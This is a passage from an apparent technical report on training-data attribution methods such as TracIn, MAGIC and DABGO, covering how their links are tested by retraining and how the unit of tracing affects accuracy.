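Curvature-based scores start from the finished network, while TracIn, introduced by Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, uses the training steps. It adds up how much the behavior changed at each step that used a given example. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that this was a new definition of influence, because earlier methods defined it through changes to the training set.

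A short training run shows the difference. Suppose the estimate of the mean starts at 0, and each training step moves it a tenth of the way toward one number. A step toward 14 moves it to 1.4. A step toward 2 then adds 0.06, a tenth of the 0.6 gap between 1.4 and 2, which brings it to 1.46. TracIn would score 14 at 1.4 and 2 at 0.06. The scores add up to 1.46, the whole change in the estimate.

Pruthi and colleagues prove that this always holds for the ideal version of their method, in which each step uses a single example. It is an attractive property for traceability, since every part of the change has an example to account for it. Real training uses a batch of examples at each step, and nobody can observe directly how much each of them contributed. TracIn therefore approximates the contribution from gradients. Because few teams save the parameters at every step, the practical version uses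 a handful of saved checkpoints:

TracIn(*i*) = Σ η ∇*L*ᵢ · ∇*L*_test

The sum runs over the checkpoints, η is the learning rate, and *L*_test is the loss on the query. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on example *i* also reduces the loss on the query.

TracIn does not predict the effect of removing an example. If the short run had skipped 14, the estimate would still have been 0 before the step with 2, and it would have ended at 0.2. It would have been lower by 1.26, not 1.4, because the step with 2 undoes a tenth of what 14 added.

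Pruthi and colleagues defend their definition using duplicates. If a dataset contains two copies of a photograph, deleting one may have no effect because the model can learn the same thing from the other. A removal score could be close to zero for both, even though together they produced the behavior. TracIn gives credit to both copies, which is probably the better answer for an assessor who wants to know where a behavior came from, but the wrong one for a team that wants to know whether deleting a photograph will fix a fault.

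The checkpoint formula also returns a score for a photograph that was never in the training set, as Pruthi and colleagues note. A high score is therefore no evidence that the network trained on the example, and only the training records can show whether it did.

Later methods have replaced TracIn in both of its uses. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) groups TracIn with LESS, which researchers use to select fine-tuning data. LESS also scores examples by how closely their gradients match those of a validation set. In-Run Data Shapley estimates how to divide credit among examples during training. MAGIC has replaced TracIn for predicting the effect of removing examples.

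### Differentiating through the whole run

MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, calculates the influence function exactly. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, because it differentiates through the training steps that actually took place. The calculation runs backward:

1. Start with the finished network and compute how the behavior depends on its parameters.
2. Go back one step, load the parameters and the batch from that step, and compute how the data weight of each example in the batch affected the behavior through that step.
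3. Compute how the behavior depends on the parameters as they were before that step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the start of training, then add up the contributions of each example.

In the short training run, the last step used the number 2, which contributed 0.06. That step preserved nine-tenths of any earlier difference in the estimate, so the contribution of 14 is 1.4 × 0.9 = 1.26, which is exactly how far the estimate falls if 14 is absent. Removing both numbers lowers the estimate by 1.46, but their scores add up to 1.32, so the straight-line approximation is still inaccurate for groups.

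In MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so only the data weights vary. Earlier methods generally aim to predict the average result over many random seeds, but MAGIC's scores apply to one particular network. That suits certification well, because an authority approves one set of parameters rather than a procedure for producing similar ones.

Storing the parameters from every training step would take far too much space, so MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few checkpoints and recomputes the steps between them. In practice, one replay takes three to five times as much compute as training the network, and each measured behavior needs a separate replay. MAGIC can be faster than TRAK or EK-FAC for a single behavior, but the compute it needs rises with each additional one, while theirs stays nearly constant.

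The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes to the data weights produce only small changes in the slopes. If doubling a tiny change in an example's data weight changes the behavior in an unrelated way, a straight line cannot predict the behavior. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Teams can often find a variant that is, but Ilyas and Engstrom say this can take work. A simpler remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. Any example that the network saw only during those steps then has no score.

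*MathaMAGICal* (2026), which applies MAGIC to the acquisition of new capabilities, likewise found that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe. An engineer who wants attribution evidence from MAGIC may therefore have to choose the recipe partly to make the scores valid. Developers of certified software already accept similar constraints, such as avoiding programming constructs that are hard to verify.

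MAGIC also works with training examples other than images and text. *GUILD* (2026) uses it with robots that learn by imitation, to estimate how giving each demonstration more or less weight would affect performance on the target task. When training is smooth and a team has the compute for the replays, MAGIC has replaced the older approximations as the most accurate way to predict the effects of small random deletions from the training data.

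### Many behaviors from fewer replays

An assessor who samples 500 behaviors would need 500 replays with MAGIC. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by measuring combinations of behaviors. The scores form a matrix with a row for each behavior and a column for each training example. Because differentiation is linear, a replay that starts from the sum of two behaviors returns the sum of their rows.

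Suppose there are three training examples and two behaviors, with the rows (2, 0, 1) and (4, 0, 2). Replaying the sum gives (6, 0, 3). One more pass, this time forward through the training run, gives each row's overlap with that result, which is 15 for the first behavior and 30 for the second. The overlap of (6, 0, 3) with itself is 45, so the estimates are one-third and two-thirds of (6, 0, 3), which match the two rows exactly.

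The shortcut works here because the rows point in the same direction. If the second row were (0, 3, 0), the replay would return (2, 3, 1), and the estimate for the first behavior would be about (0.71, 1.07, 0.36). The second training example would then get the highest score for a behavior it does not affect. A second replay with a different combination would correct the error, but a team that could run only a few replays wouldn't know which rows needed a second one.

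Chen and colleagues offer two rules for choosing the combinations. MAGE minimizes the total error in the matrix, so behaviors with large scores dominate. SPELL gives each behavior equal importance and is designed to predict the results of retraining. SPELL is probably the better choice for an assessment, because a behavior with small scores may be as important for safety as one with large scores. But with 50 replays for 500 behaviors, SPELL kept less than 40% of MAGIC's accuracy score, so it would make more sense for finding candidates for a full replay than for producing finished links.

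*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by reversing the calculation. Its method, DABGO, starts with a text the model generated and makes two copies of the model. It trains one copy for ten steps to make the text more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. The training passages whose loss differs most between the copies get the highest scores. This needs no gradients for individual training passages at query time, but it assumes that influence is roughly the same in both directions. Because the score is an absolute difference, it does not show whether a passage made the output more or less likely.

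### Matching text and finding causes

OLMoTrace, the text-matching tool that traced the wording of the Celine Dion biography, uses an index called a suffix array. The index sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. For each word in the output, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of text starting there that also occurs in the training data. It trims the ends of these matches so that they don't split words, discards any match that lies inside a longer one, and shows the rest with their sources.

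OLMoTrace does not use the model to find matches, so it would return the same ones if a person had typed the sentence. A match shows that the training data contains the wording, which a reviewer can confirm in seconds by reading both texts. But the model might have written the same thing without that passage, which may be one of thousands that contain the phrase. Barez and colleagues also point out that for translations, poetry or reasoning, matching fragments do not explain how the model combined what it had learned.

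Shared wording can still be a useful clue. Berdoz and colleagues compared DABGO with BM25, a standard method for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. They gave the model one more training step on the passages each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. For factual sentences, BM25's top-ranked passage had a larger effect than DABGO's. For text in the style of particular authors, DABGO's passages had the larger effect, presumably because writers can share a style without sharing many phrases.

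Causal attribution can also be ambiguous. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a training text may get a high score because it shares a feature with the query other than the one under investigation. For example, if a detector misses a pedestrian with an umbrella, the highest-scoring photographs may have affected the result because they show rain. A reviewer who assumed that the umbrella was the reason would then be wrong, even if the causal estimate was right.

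*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) notes that someone acting in bad faith could try several kinds of attribution method and report only the one that supports a preferred claim. An assessor could guard against this by requiring the project to name its method in the plans, before anyone has seen the scores.

| Method | What a strong link means | What it assumes | Status in 2026 |
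|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang's influence functions | Removing the example would change the behavior | The loss has one minimum, and training reached it | The origin of most later methods; not reliable for large networks |
| EK-FAC | The finished network would respond to slightly more emphasis on the example | Changes stay small, and layers have independent curvature | A component of newer methods such as ASTRA |
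| TRAK | Removing the example would change the behavior, on average over training runs | The network is nearly linear around its parameters, and short gradients keep enough information | Succeeded by LoGRA, TrackStar and LoRIF |
| Datamodels | Including the example changed the behavior in networks trained on random subsets | Effects add up, and results from subsets apply to the full dataset | Too expensive for large networks; TRAK was the cheaper replacement |
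| TracIn | Training steps on the example moved the behavior | A few checkpoints represent the whole run | Succeeded by LESS for data selection and MAGIC for predicting removals |
| MAGIC | Removing the example would change this particular network's behavior | Training is smooth and exactly repeatable, and the removal is small | The most accurate option for a few behaviors |
| MAGE and SPELL | The same as MAGIC, with added estimation error | The behaviors have enough in common for a few replays to cover them | New, for large sets of behaviors |
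| DABGO | Training on the output changes the loss on the example | Influence is similar in both directions | New, with tests on small language models |
| OLMoTrace | The example contains the same wording as the output | Nothing about the model; the index must cover the training data | In use for finding sources, not causes |

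## Testing the links by retraining

A reviewer can confirm a text match by reading two passages, but to confirm that a training photograph affects what a network does, someone has to remove it from the training data, retrain the network and compare the results. This counterfactual retraining checks an attribution score, just as reading the function checks the "REQ_123" comment. Retraining for every score would take too much computing, so a team has to test a sample of predictions and decide how far to trust the rest.

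### The linear datamodeling score

The usual measure of an attribution method's accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To calculate it for one behavior, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. For each subset, add up the attribution scores to predict how a network trained on it would behave.
3. Train a network on each subset and measure the behavior.
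4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements.

A rank correlation of 1 means the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means they are no better than chance. Researchers usually average this correlation over many behaviors.

Suppose the behavior is a pedestrian detector's loss on one test photograph of a person with an umbrella. The team trains five new networks, each without a different random 1% of the training photographs:

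| Photographs removed | Predicted rise in loss | Actual rise in loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.20 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.40 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5 | 5 |

The rank correlation for *n* subsets is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a subset's two ranks. The ranks differ by one for B and for C, so the LDS is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

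An LDS of 0.9 is very good, but the actual rises in loss are 7 to 15 times the predicted ones. If the detector misses the pedestrian whenever the loss rises by more than 0.25, removing B, D or E causes a miss, but a team that relied on the predictions would expect none.

The influence function for a mean has the same weakness. If someone removes any two of the numbers 2, 4, 4, 6 and 14, the predicted shift in the mean is exactly 40% too small, yet the LDS is a perfect 1.

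Real models show the same pattern. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) reports a strong correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing groups of examples, although the predictions were too small. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) found that influence functions tend to underestimate the effects of removing data even in logistic regression, a very simple classifier. The problem is worst when the model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. They also describe a way to plant harmful data that escapes detection by exploiting this error. An assessor should therefore check the size of an effect as well as its rank.

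The LDS also tests only sums of individual scores, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out. Suppose there are two groups of umbrella photographs and two of night photographs, and a detector needs at least one group of each kind. All four groups matter equally, so they get equal scores, and the predicted result is the same for all six pairs. But a network trained on both umbrella groups fails, while one trained on an umbrella group and a night group works. Adding up one score per group can't capture this difference, whatever the scores are.

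Two other measures rely on retraining. Leave-one-out correlation compares the predicted effects of removing single examples with the actual effects. The brittleness test, described in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), counts how many of the highest-scoring examples a team must remove before a given prediction flips. This test is more relevant to an assessor investigating a fault, because it removes the examples that supposedly caused the fault, while the random subsets used for the LDS leave out few of them. According to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), all three measures typically need hundreds or thousands of retrainings.

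### MAGIC's accuracy

MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, has the best published results. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random subsets of 1% of the training data. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it reached 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

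MAGIC's predicted losses were also close in size to the actual ones, whereas the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale those predictions to show them on the same graph.

These results show that attribution links can be verified under favorable conditions. The Gemma test covered only fine-tuning, and it used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. *MathaMAGICal* found agreement close to chance over a full pretraining run of a much smaller model. MAGIC's accuracy also declines as the removals grow, and Ilyas and Engstrom report a visible drop by the time removals reach 20%.

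Ilyas and Engstrom also kept the seed fixed when they retrained. This makes the test harder for the earlier methods, which are designed to predict an average over many seeds, and probably explains some of the gap between 0.25 and 0.96.

The removals were also random, and most of the 500 pictures in 1% of CIFAR-10 have little to do with any particular test picture. A trace link concerns the few examples with the highest scores, and removing them all at once may change the network too much for a linear prediction to hold.

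### How many subsets and seeds a test needs

If a link concerns the average behavior over many seeds, chance variation makes every method look worse than it is. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate by how much. Let λ be the variance in behavior due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and let *R* be the number of seeds per subset. Then for an ordinary correlation:

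observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*)

A rank correlation shrinks in much the same way. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with half the data removed each time, λ was typically 3.43. A perfect attribution method would therefore get a correlation of 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five, and an assessor who required 0.8 would reject it in both cases. For BERT, a language model fine-tuned on a question-answering dataset, λ was 0.19, and a perfect method would get 0.92 with a single seed.

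Training with more seeds reduces the problem, but Vary and colleagues offer a solution that takes less compute. They train at least two networks on each subset, use the differences between them to estimate the variance due to chance, and subtract it. This reproduced the usual five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings. They could check the method thoroughly because they had already trained ResNet-9 on 300 subsets with 40 seeds each, or 12,000 times in all.

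Using few subsets also biases the LDS, and Vary and colleagues correct for that too. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it, and four subsets gave a typical error of only 3.2%.

That last figure is an average over 2,000 test pictures, where errors on individual pictures largely cancel out, so it does not justify using only four subsets to test one link. Four subsets have only 24 possible orders, so meaningless scores would rank them perfectly one time in 24. With 32 subsets, meaningless scores would produce a correlation beyond ±0.35 only about one time in 20.

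### Where the errors come from

A failed test is more useful if the team can find out why it failed. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of methods that follow the training run into three kinds. Configuration errors arise when the attribution formula does not match how the team trained the network. Algorithm errors come from approximations, such as treating a curve as a straight line. System errors, which were relatively small, come from rounding and from small inconsistencies in how graphics processors carry out calculations.

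The largest configuration error concerned the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, which adjusts each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. Removing an example therefore changes how AdamW scales later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that includes this effect and compared both formulas with retraining. In each retraining, they left one example out of one step:

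| Network and dataset | Learning rate | Correlation, plain formula | Correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

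The correct formula helped in every case, but the scores were still inaccurate when the learning rate was high. The largest relative improvement, 500%, only raised a correlation from 0.015 to 0.090. A high learning rate makes each training step larger, so a straight line approximates it less well, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps. Scores were therefore more accurate for examples used near the end of training than for earlier ones.

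For certification, a test result therefore applies only to the method and training recipe tested. A team that validated its scores for Llama at the lowest learning rate could not reuse the result at the highest, where the correlation was less than half as large.

Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. On two small networks, these estimates correlated with the actual errors at 0.83 to 0.89. If the method works as well on larger networks, an assessor could use it to choose the least reliable links for testing by retraining. The study did not cover MAGIC, reinforcement learning or models larger than Llama 3.2-1B.

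### BehaviorTrace: a known cause that attribution could not find

Nautiyal created BehaviorTrace, an open set of tests for attribution in reinforcement learning, using the model that learned to answer "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". In the first 200 of the main experiment's 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, Nautiyal gave a bonus reward to rollouts that contained QZXBT if a random draw had made them eligible. Retraining in a closely matched earlier setup had confirmed that such rollouts strengthened the habit. Nautiyal then tested whether attribution methods could find these rollouts.

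The first test ranked rollouts using a single gradient for each training step. Nautiyal measured precision, the share of the top-ranked rollouts that had really earned the bonus:

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the habit's gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
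| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The three targeted methods had more than four times the precision of chance. But a ranking by gradient size alone, which doesn't use the habit, matched or beat all of them with two of the three seeds.

The training algorithm, GRPO, explains this result. It compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If they all earn the same reward, none is above average and the gradient is zero. The bonus made rewards differ, so steps with bonus rollouts tended to have large gradients. The methods had only identified which steps changed the model. When Nautiyal considered only the early steps with nonzero gradients, every method, including a random ranking, scored within about 0.03 of chance. No method could have done much better, because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient.

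The second test therefore used a separate gradient for each rollout. It measured how often a method ranked a response with QZXBT above one without it for the same prompt, so chance is 0.5. With seed 2, the best similarity method scored 0.669. A simple measure of fluency, the average log-probability the model assigned to the response's words, scored 0.724. By this point, 82% to 93% of responses contained QZXBT, so a response without it was unusual for the model, and a method could seem to detect the habit when it only detected text that was typical for the model.

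Nautiyal then removed the effect of fluency statistically:

| Seed | Similarity to the habit | Gradient size alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

The measure that performed better differed from seed to seed. When Nautiyal generated new responses from the same seed 1 model, the similarity score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer distinguishable from chance. None of the three seeds met the success criteria Nautiyal had set in advance. A team that ran only seed 1 could have reported that attribution worked without finding any contrary evidence in its own data.

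One signal did hold for all three seeds. The gradient of the QZXBT tokens pointed in a similar direction to a target built from responses in which the word had actually occurred. When Nautiyal instead built the target by placing QZXBT at the start of a reply, the similarity was near zero or negative.

Nautiyal also reports two mistakes that could easily have gone unnoticed. An early version of the software recorded only the first 65,536 parameters, which included none for the token QZXBT. Later, a training run resumed from an interrupted one without warning and mixed the files of both. The mixed run passed a basic check that training had taken place, and only a stricter integrity check caught the problem.

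The study is small, with one model family and one artificial word, and the second test included only one type of attribution method. It also used newly generated responses, because the training logs contained only hashes (short codes computed from a text) in place of the original rollouts. A simple search for "QZXBT" would have found nearly all the right rollouts, so the study cannot show how attribution performs on behaviors without such an obvious marker. But it does show how easily a wrong link can look right. Nautiyal's checklist translates into controls that an assessor should demand:

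- *Gradient size.* The method must beat a ranking by gradient size alone.
- *Fluency.* For a language model, it must also beat a ranking by how typical each text is of the model.
- *Room to succeed.* Before setting a threshold, the team works out the scores that chance and a perfect method would get.
- *Coverage.* The team shows that the stored gradients include the parameters involved in the behavior.
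- *Realistic targets.* The team builds the target from real occurrences of the behavior.
- *Repetition.* The result holds for several seeds and several sets of generated responses.

### Cheaper checks

Retraining the largest models is infeasible. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues instead used a tail-patch test on a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens. The test gives the finished model one more training step on a high-scoring example and measures how much more likely the output becomes. They averaged this change over the ten highest-scoring examples for each output.

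In *LoRIF*'s experiments, tail-patch results closely tracked the LDS for every attribution method except one, so the test is a reasonable way to choose between methods. But it shows only that an example can influence the finished model, not that it did so during training, so a passage the model had never seen could pass.

The test also needs a baseline. In experiments on literary texts by Berdoz and colleagues, a step on one random passage changed the probability of the output by 43% on average. The top passage from TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' method, changed it by 62%, only 19 percentage points more. The measure in *STRIDE* (2026) subtracts the change produced by random examples.

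Berdoz and colleagues checked their tail-patch results by retraining without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages, at most 0.6% of the training set. Removing the passages chosen by their own method, DABGO, raised the loss the most. They ran this check on only four generated texts, so it is better evidence for the ranking of methods than for any single link.

Another approach is to plant invented facts in the training data. The correct source is then certain, because the model could not have learned the fact anywhere else. *DataDignity* (2026) trains models on invented encyclopedia articles, adds look-alike articles as decoys, and checks whether each attribution method ranks the true source near the top. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses invented functions and rules in the same way.

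Planted facts are unusually easy to trace because the model learns each one from only a few documents. Thousands of photographs may contribute to recognizing a pedestrian, and a method that finds one invented article may fail to find them. The scoring can also be too strict if it counts only the source article as correct, since other documents may have influenced the model. Chang and colleagues found that BM25, which matches words, was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that moved the model toward predicting it.

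*Under the Influence* describes a compromise that works with natural data. The researchers trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences that had a certain property, such as reflexive pronouns like "himself", to confirm that the model's ability to handle the property came from those sentences. Then they checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property. This procedure needs only one extra model per property, but it works only for properties that a filter can isolate.

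### Whether usefulness is a better standard

Matlin and colleagues argue that the field should instead judge attribution by whether it improves decisions about pretraining data. In their view, attribution should reveal general properties of useful data, which developers can then use to select new data without calculating more scores. Their position would fail if selecting data by these properties did not beat less compute-intensive methods at equal total compute, including the compute spent on discovering the properties.

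A 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues traced toxic language in a small model to its training data. Removing the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. The researchers then found that single words and local context were driving the scores. When they penalized groups of high-scoring tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Attribution was therefore useful for reducing toxicity, even though the document scores were a poor guide to what to remove.

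This standard is practical at a scale where nobody can test individual links, and it still involves a retraining experiment, since it compares models trained with and without a new data policy. *DATE-LM* (2025) similarly tests attribution methods on tasks such as data selection and toxicity filtering, and compares them with simpler baselines.

But an assessor who asks why a car brakes for no apparent reason needs the right explanation. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that a successful change to the data does not confirm the explanation behind it. A correct link may also be useless for future training because the model has already learned all it can from the example. Evidence of usefulness can support a team's choice of data, but it can't replace testing the links the team submits.

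### An acceptance test for a link

No standard yet defines such a test, but the results above suggest what one should contain. The runway sign classifier, which has 275 training pictures, is small enough to serve as an example. Suppose the team claims, for each of several behaviors, that a specific group of 14 pictures (about 5% of the data) is largely responsible.

1. *Declare everything first.* Before calculating any scores, the team records the behaviors, how it will measure them, the attribution method, the training recipe, the size of the removals and the thresholds for passing. It also records whether its claims concern one particular network or an average over seeds. It must later report every method it tried, which prevents the selective reporting that *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* warns about.
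2. *Let the assessor choose.* The assessor draws 32 random subsets, each missing 14 pictures, and selects ten of the claimed links. For each link, the assessor also picks two control groups of 14: one at random, and one of pictures that look relevant but have low scores. The team submits its predictions before anyone retrains.
3. *Retrain with three seeds.* The random subsets take 96 training runs. The ten links take another 90, because each involves three removals and three seeds. If the claims concern particular networks, the team trains three networks, calculates scores for each, and keeps each one's seed fixed when retraining it. If they concern an average, the retraining seeds must differ from those used to calculate the scores, and the team corrects for chance as Vary and colleagues do.
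4. *Check order, size and direction.* The rank correlation over the random subsets might have to reach 0.8. For each link, the actual effect might have to be between half and twice the predicted one, in the same direction with all three seeds, and larger than the effect of either control group.
5. *Compare with trivial rankings.* The team repeats the comparison using gradient size and visual similarity in place of the attribution scores. If either predicts the results as well, the scores have added nothing.
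6. *Keep the failures.* A failed link stays in the record, and the assessor samples more links of the same kind, as in an ordinary audit. If the seeds disagree, the link remains unproved.

The thresholds are illustrative, and a project at a higher assurance level might need stricter ones. The assessor has to choose the subsets because a team that chose its own could pick removals it already knew its method predicted well. Testers have to work from requirements for the same reason.

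A pass would apply only to this classifier, training recipe and amount of data removed, so changing the learning rate would require a new test. The 186 training runs are practical for a network that learns from 275 pictures. For a large language model, a team might manage that many runs of a short fine-tuning stage while keeping the pretrained model fixed, but this would not test the links to the pretraining data.

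## Choosing the size of the unit to trace

The acceptance test for the runway sign classifier linked each behavior to a group of 14 pictures. No attribution method requires that size, and the team could have scored single pictures or all the pictures taken at night. For a language model, the unit can be anything from a single token to a whole phase of training. Small units make review easier, because a reviewer has to be able to read and judge the item at the end of a link. But the link should also hold when someone repeats the training, and that mostly favors large units.

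| Unit | Example | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The "25" in "tighten to 25 Nm" | Shows the reviewer the exact words | Means little without the text around it |
| Document | One page of a maintenance manual | Has a source and a date, and the team can delete it | The few words that matter may be lost among hundreds |
| Block | 512 consecutive tokens | Matches what the training program processes | May hold many unrelated items, and its importance can change with every run |
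| Data family | All the arithmetic problems with worked solutions | The team can state what it is for | Too large to read in full |
| Training phase | Pretraining or fine-tuning | The team can measure its effect by testing saved checkpoints | Does not identify any particular data |

### How averaging buries the evidence

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduces the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which shows how a score for a whole document can go wrong. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, on invented facts. One task teaches the model 50 made-up functions, each of which returns a fixed value whatever its input. The documents about each function come in seven styles, including tutorials, cheat sheets and unit tests. The trained model then completes a sentence like "The output of f2(67) is", and each attribution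 method has to find the documents about f2, though none of them uses that phrasing.

When 50 documents state a fact, recall is the fraction of those 50 that a method ranks in its top 50. TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The recall of a TRAK version that kept 32 times as many numbers per gradient fell from 0.97 to 0.51, so compression explains only part of TRAK's drop. The researchers also added decoys, one-line texts that copy the question's wording but describe a different function. With decoys in the data, TRAK found almost none of the right documents, and EK-FAC's average recall was 0.06. BM25 still found nearly all of them by matching the functions' names.

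The gradient methods failed because the evidence is in a few tokens and the standard score averages over the whole document. Suppose ten tokens in a 240-token document score 5 each and the rest score 0. The average is 0.21. A 12-token decoy in which two tokens score 2 each and the rest score 0 averages 0.33, so it ranks higher. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each text gives the document 5 and the decoy 0.4.

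The loss function adds to the problem. Language models train on cross-entropy, which for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave the token. For scoring, the researchers replaced it with the negative log-odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to *p* is −1/*p*, and that of the negative log-odds is −1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), so for every token:

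gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − *p*) × gradient of negative log-odds

Once the model has learned what f2 returns, it predicts that value in the training documents with near certainty. At *p* = 0.99, the factor 1 − *p* is 0.01. For a word the model predicts poorly, with *p* = 0.2, the factor is 0.8, so cross-entropy gives that word 80 times the relative weight of the token that states the fact. This makes the source of a fact harder to find in a cross-entropy gradient as the model learns the fact better.

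In one test with decoys and 50 documents per fact, a plain comparison of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing only the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Averaged over all tasks, the two changes together raised the recall of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

In a harder task, where the model learns rules such as sending luggage with a red strap to a queue called Birch, the two changes raised EK-FAC's average recall only from 0.19 to 0.55. Stating a rule takes more words than stating a function's value, and the best number of tokens to keep was larger. A team working with real data would have no list of correct documents for choosing that number.

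Nautiyal found similar dilution in reinforcement learning. The QZXBT tokens were a small part of the response, so their signal was lost in the gradient of the whole response.

A token's score does not predict the effect of deleting that token, because the network's processing of each token depends on the text before it. Token scores are more useful for highlighting text in a document that the team can remove as a whole to test its effect.

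### Results on real facts

The CATT researchers also tried their two changes on FTRACE-TREX, an older benchmark of real facts with about 1.56 million training examples. They picked 50 facts, which 11,522 of the examples state. For each method they removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples, retrained with eight seeds and measured how far accuracy on the 50 facts fell, in percentage points:

| Method | Original score | Negative log-odds | Negative log-odds, top ten tokens |
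|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | Not available |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Gradient comparison | 7 | 22 | 23 |

The new loss helped every method, but keeping only the top tokens made little difference. The benefit of token scores therefore depends on how concentrated the evidence is.

Removing every example that states one of the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the top examples from the improved rankings lowered it far more, and also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by 8 to 15 points. Some of these examples teach the general pattern of an answer. A reviewer who expected each fact to trace to the sentences that state it would have rejected many of the links with the largest effects. For facts like these, the model seems to learn more from groups of similar sentences than from individual ones.

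### How much of a training run a score can cover

A score also covers either the whole training run or a short window within it. *MathaMAGICal* compares the two in small language models that learned from equal amounts of web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families: worked examples, which state a problem and solve it step by step; primitive facts, which are single operations such as 88 × 2 = 176; verbal procedures, which describe the steps in English; and code traces, which present the steps as lines of a program. The test consisted of 200 problems with an addition followed by a multiplication, a sequence that never appeared in training. The researchers used MAGIC to score 512-token blocks by their effect on the test loss.

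Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the gradient that MAGIC carries backward through training grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at every step. At 0.4%, this compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, far more than a standard 32-bit number can hold, and 45% of the block scores overflowed. Capping the gradient kept the scores finite but did not make them accurate. Their rank correlation with actual retraining (LDS) was 0.22 and 0.17 on two seeds, neither distinguishable from chance.

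Windows of 100 steps worked much better. The researchers started four of them from checkpoints at which a model with 152 million weights solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the problems. The median LDS was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the one that started at 17 solved problems, when the skill was just appearing. On a smaller model, accuracy dropped quickly as the window grew. It was between 0.57 and 0.94 at 100 steps, 0.28 at 200 and −0.08 at 400.

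Deng and colleagues traced such errors to the learning rate and the number of remaining steps. They saw a related pattern when they used scores to select training data. Looking a small or moderate number of steps ahead worked at least as well as scoring over the whole run, and the best number of steps grew as the learning rate fell. A window length that works for one training recipe may therefore be too long for another.

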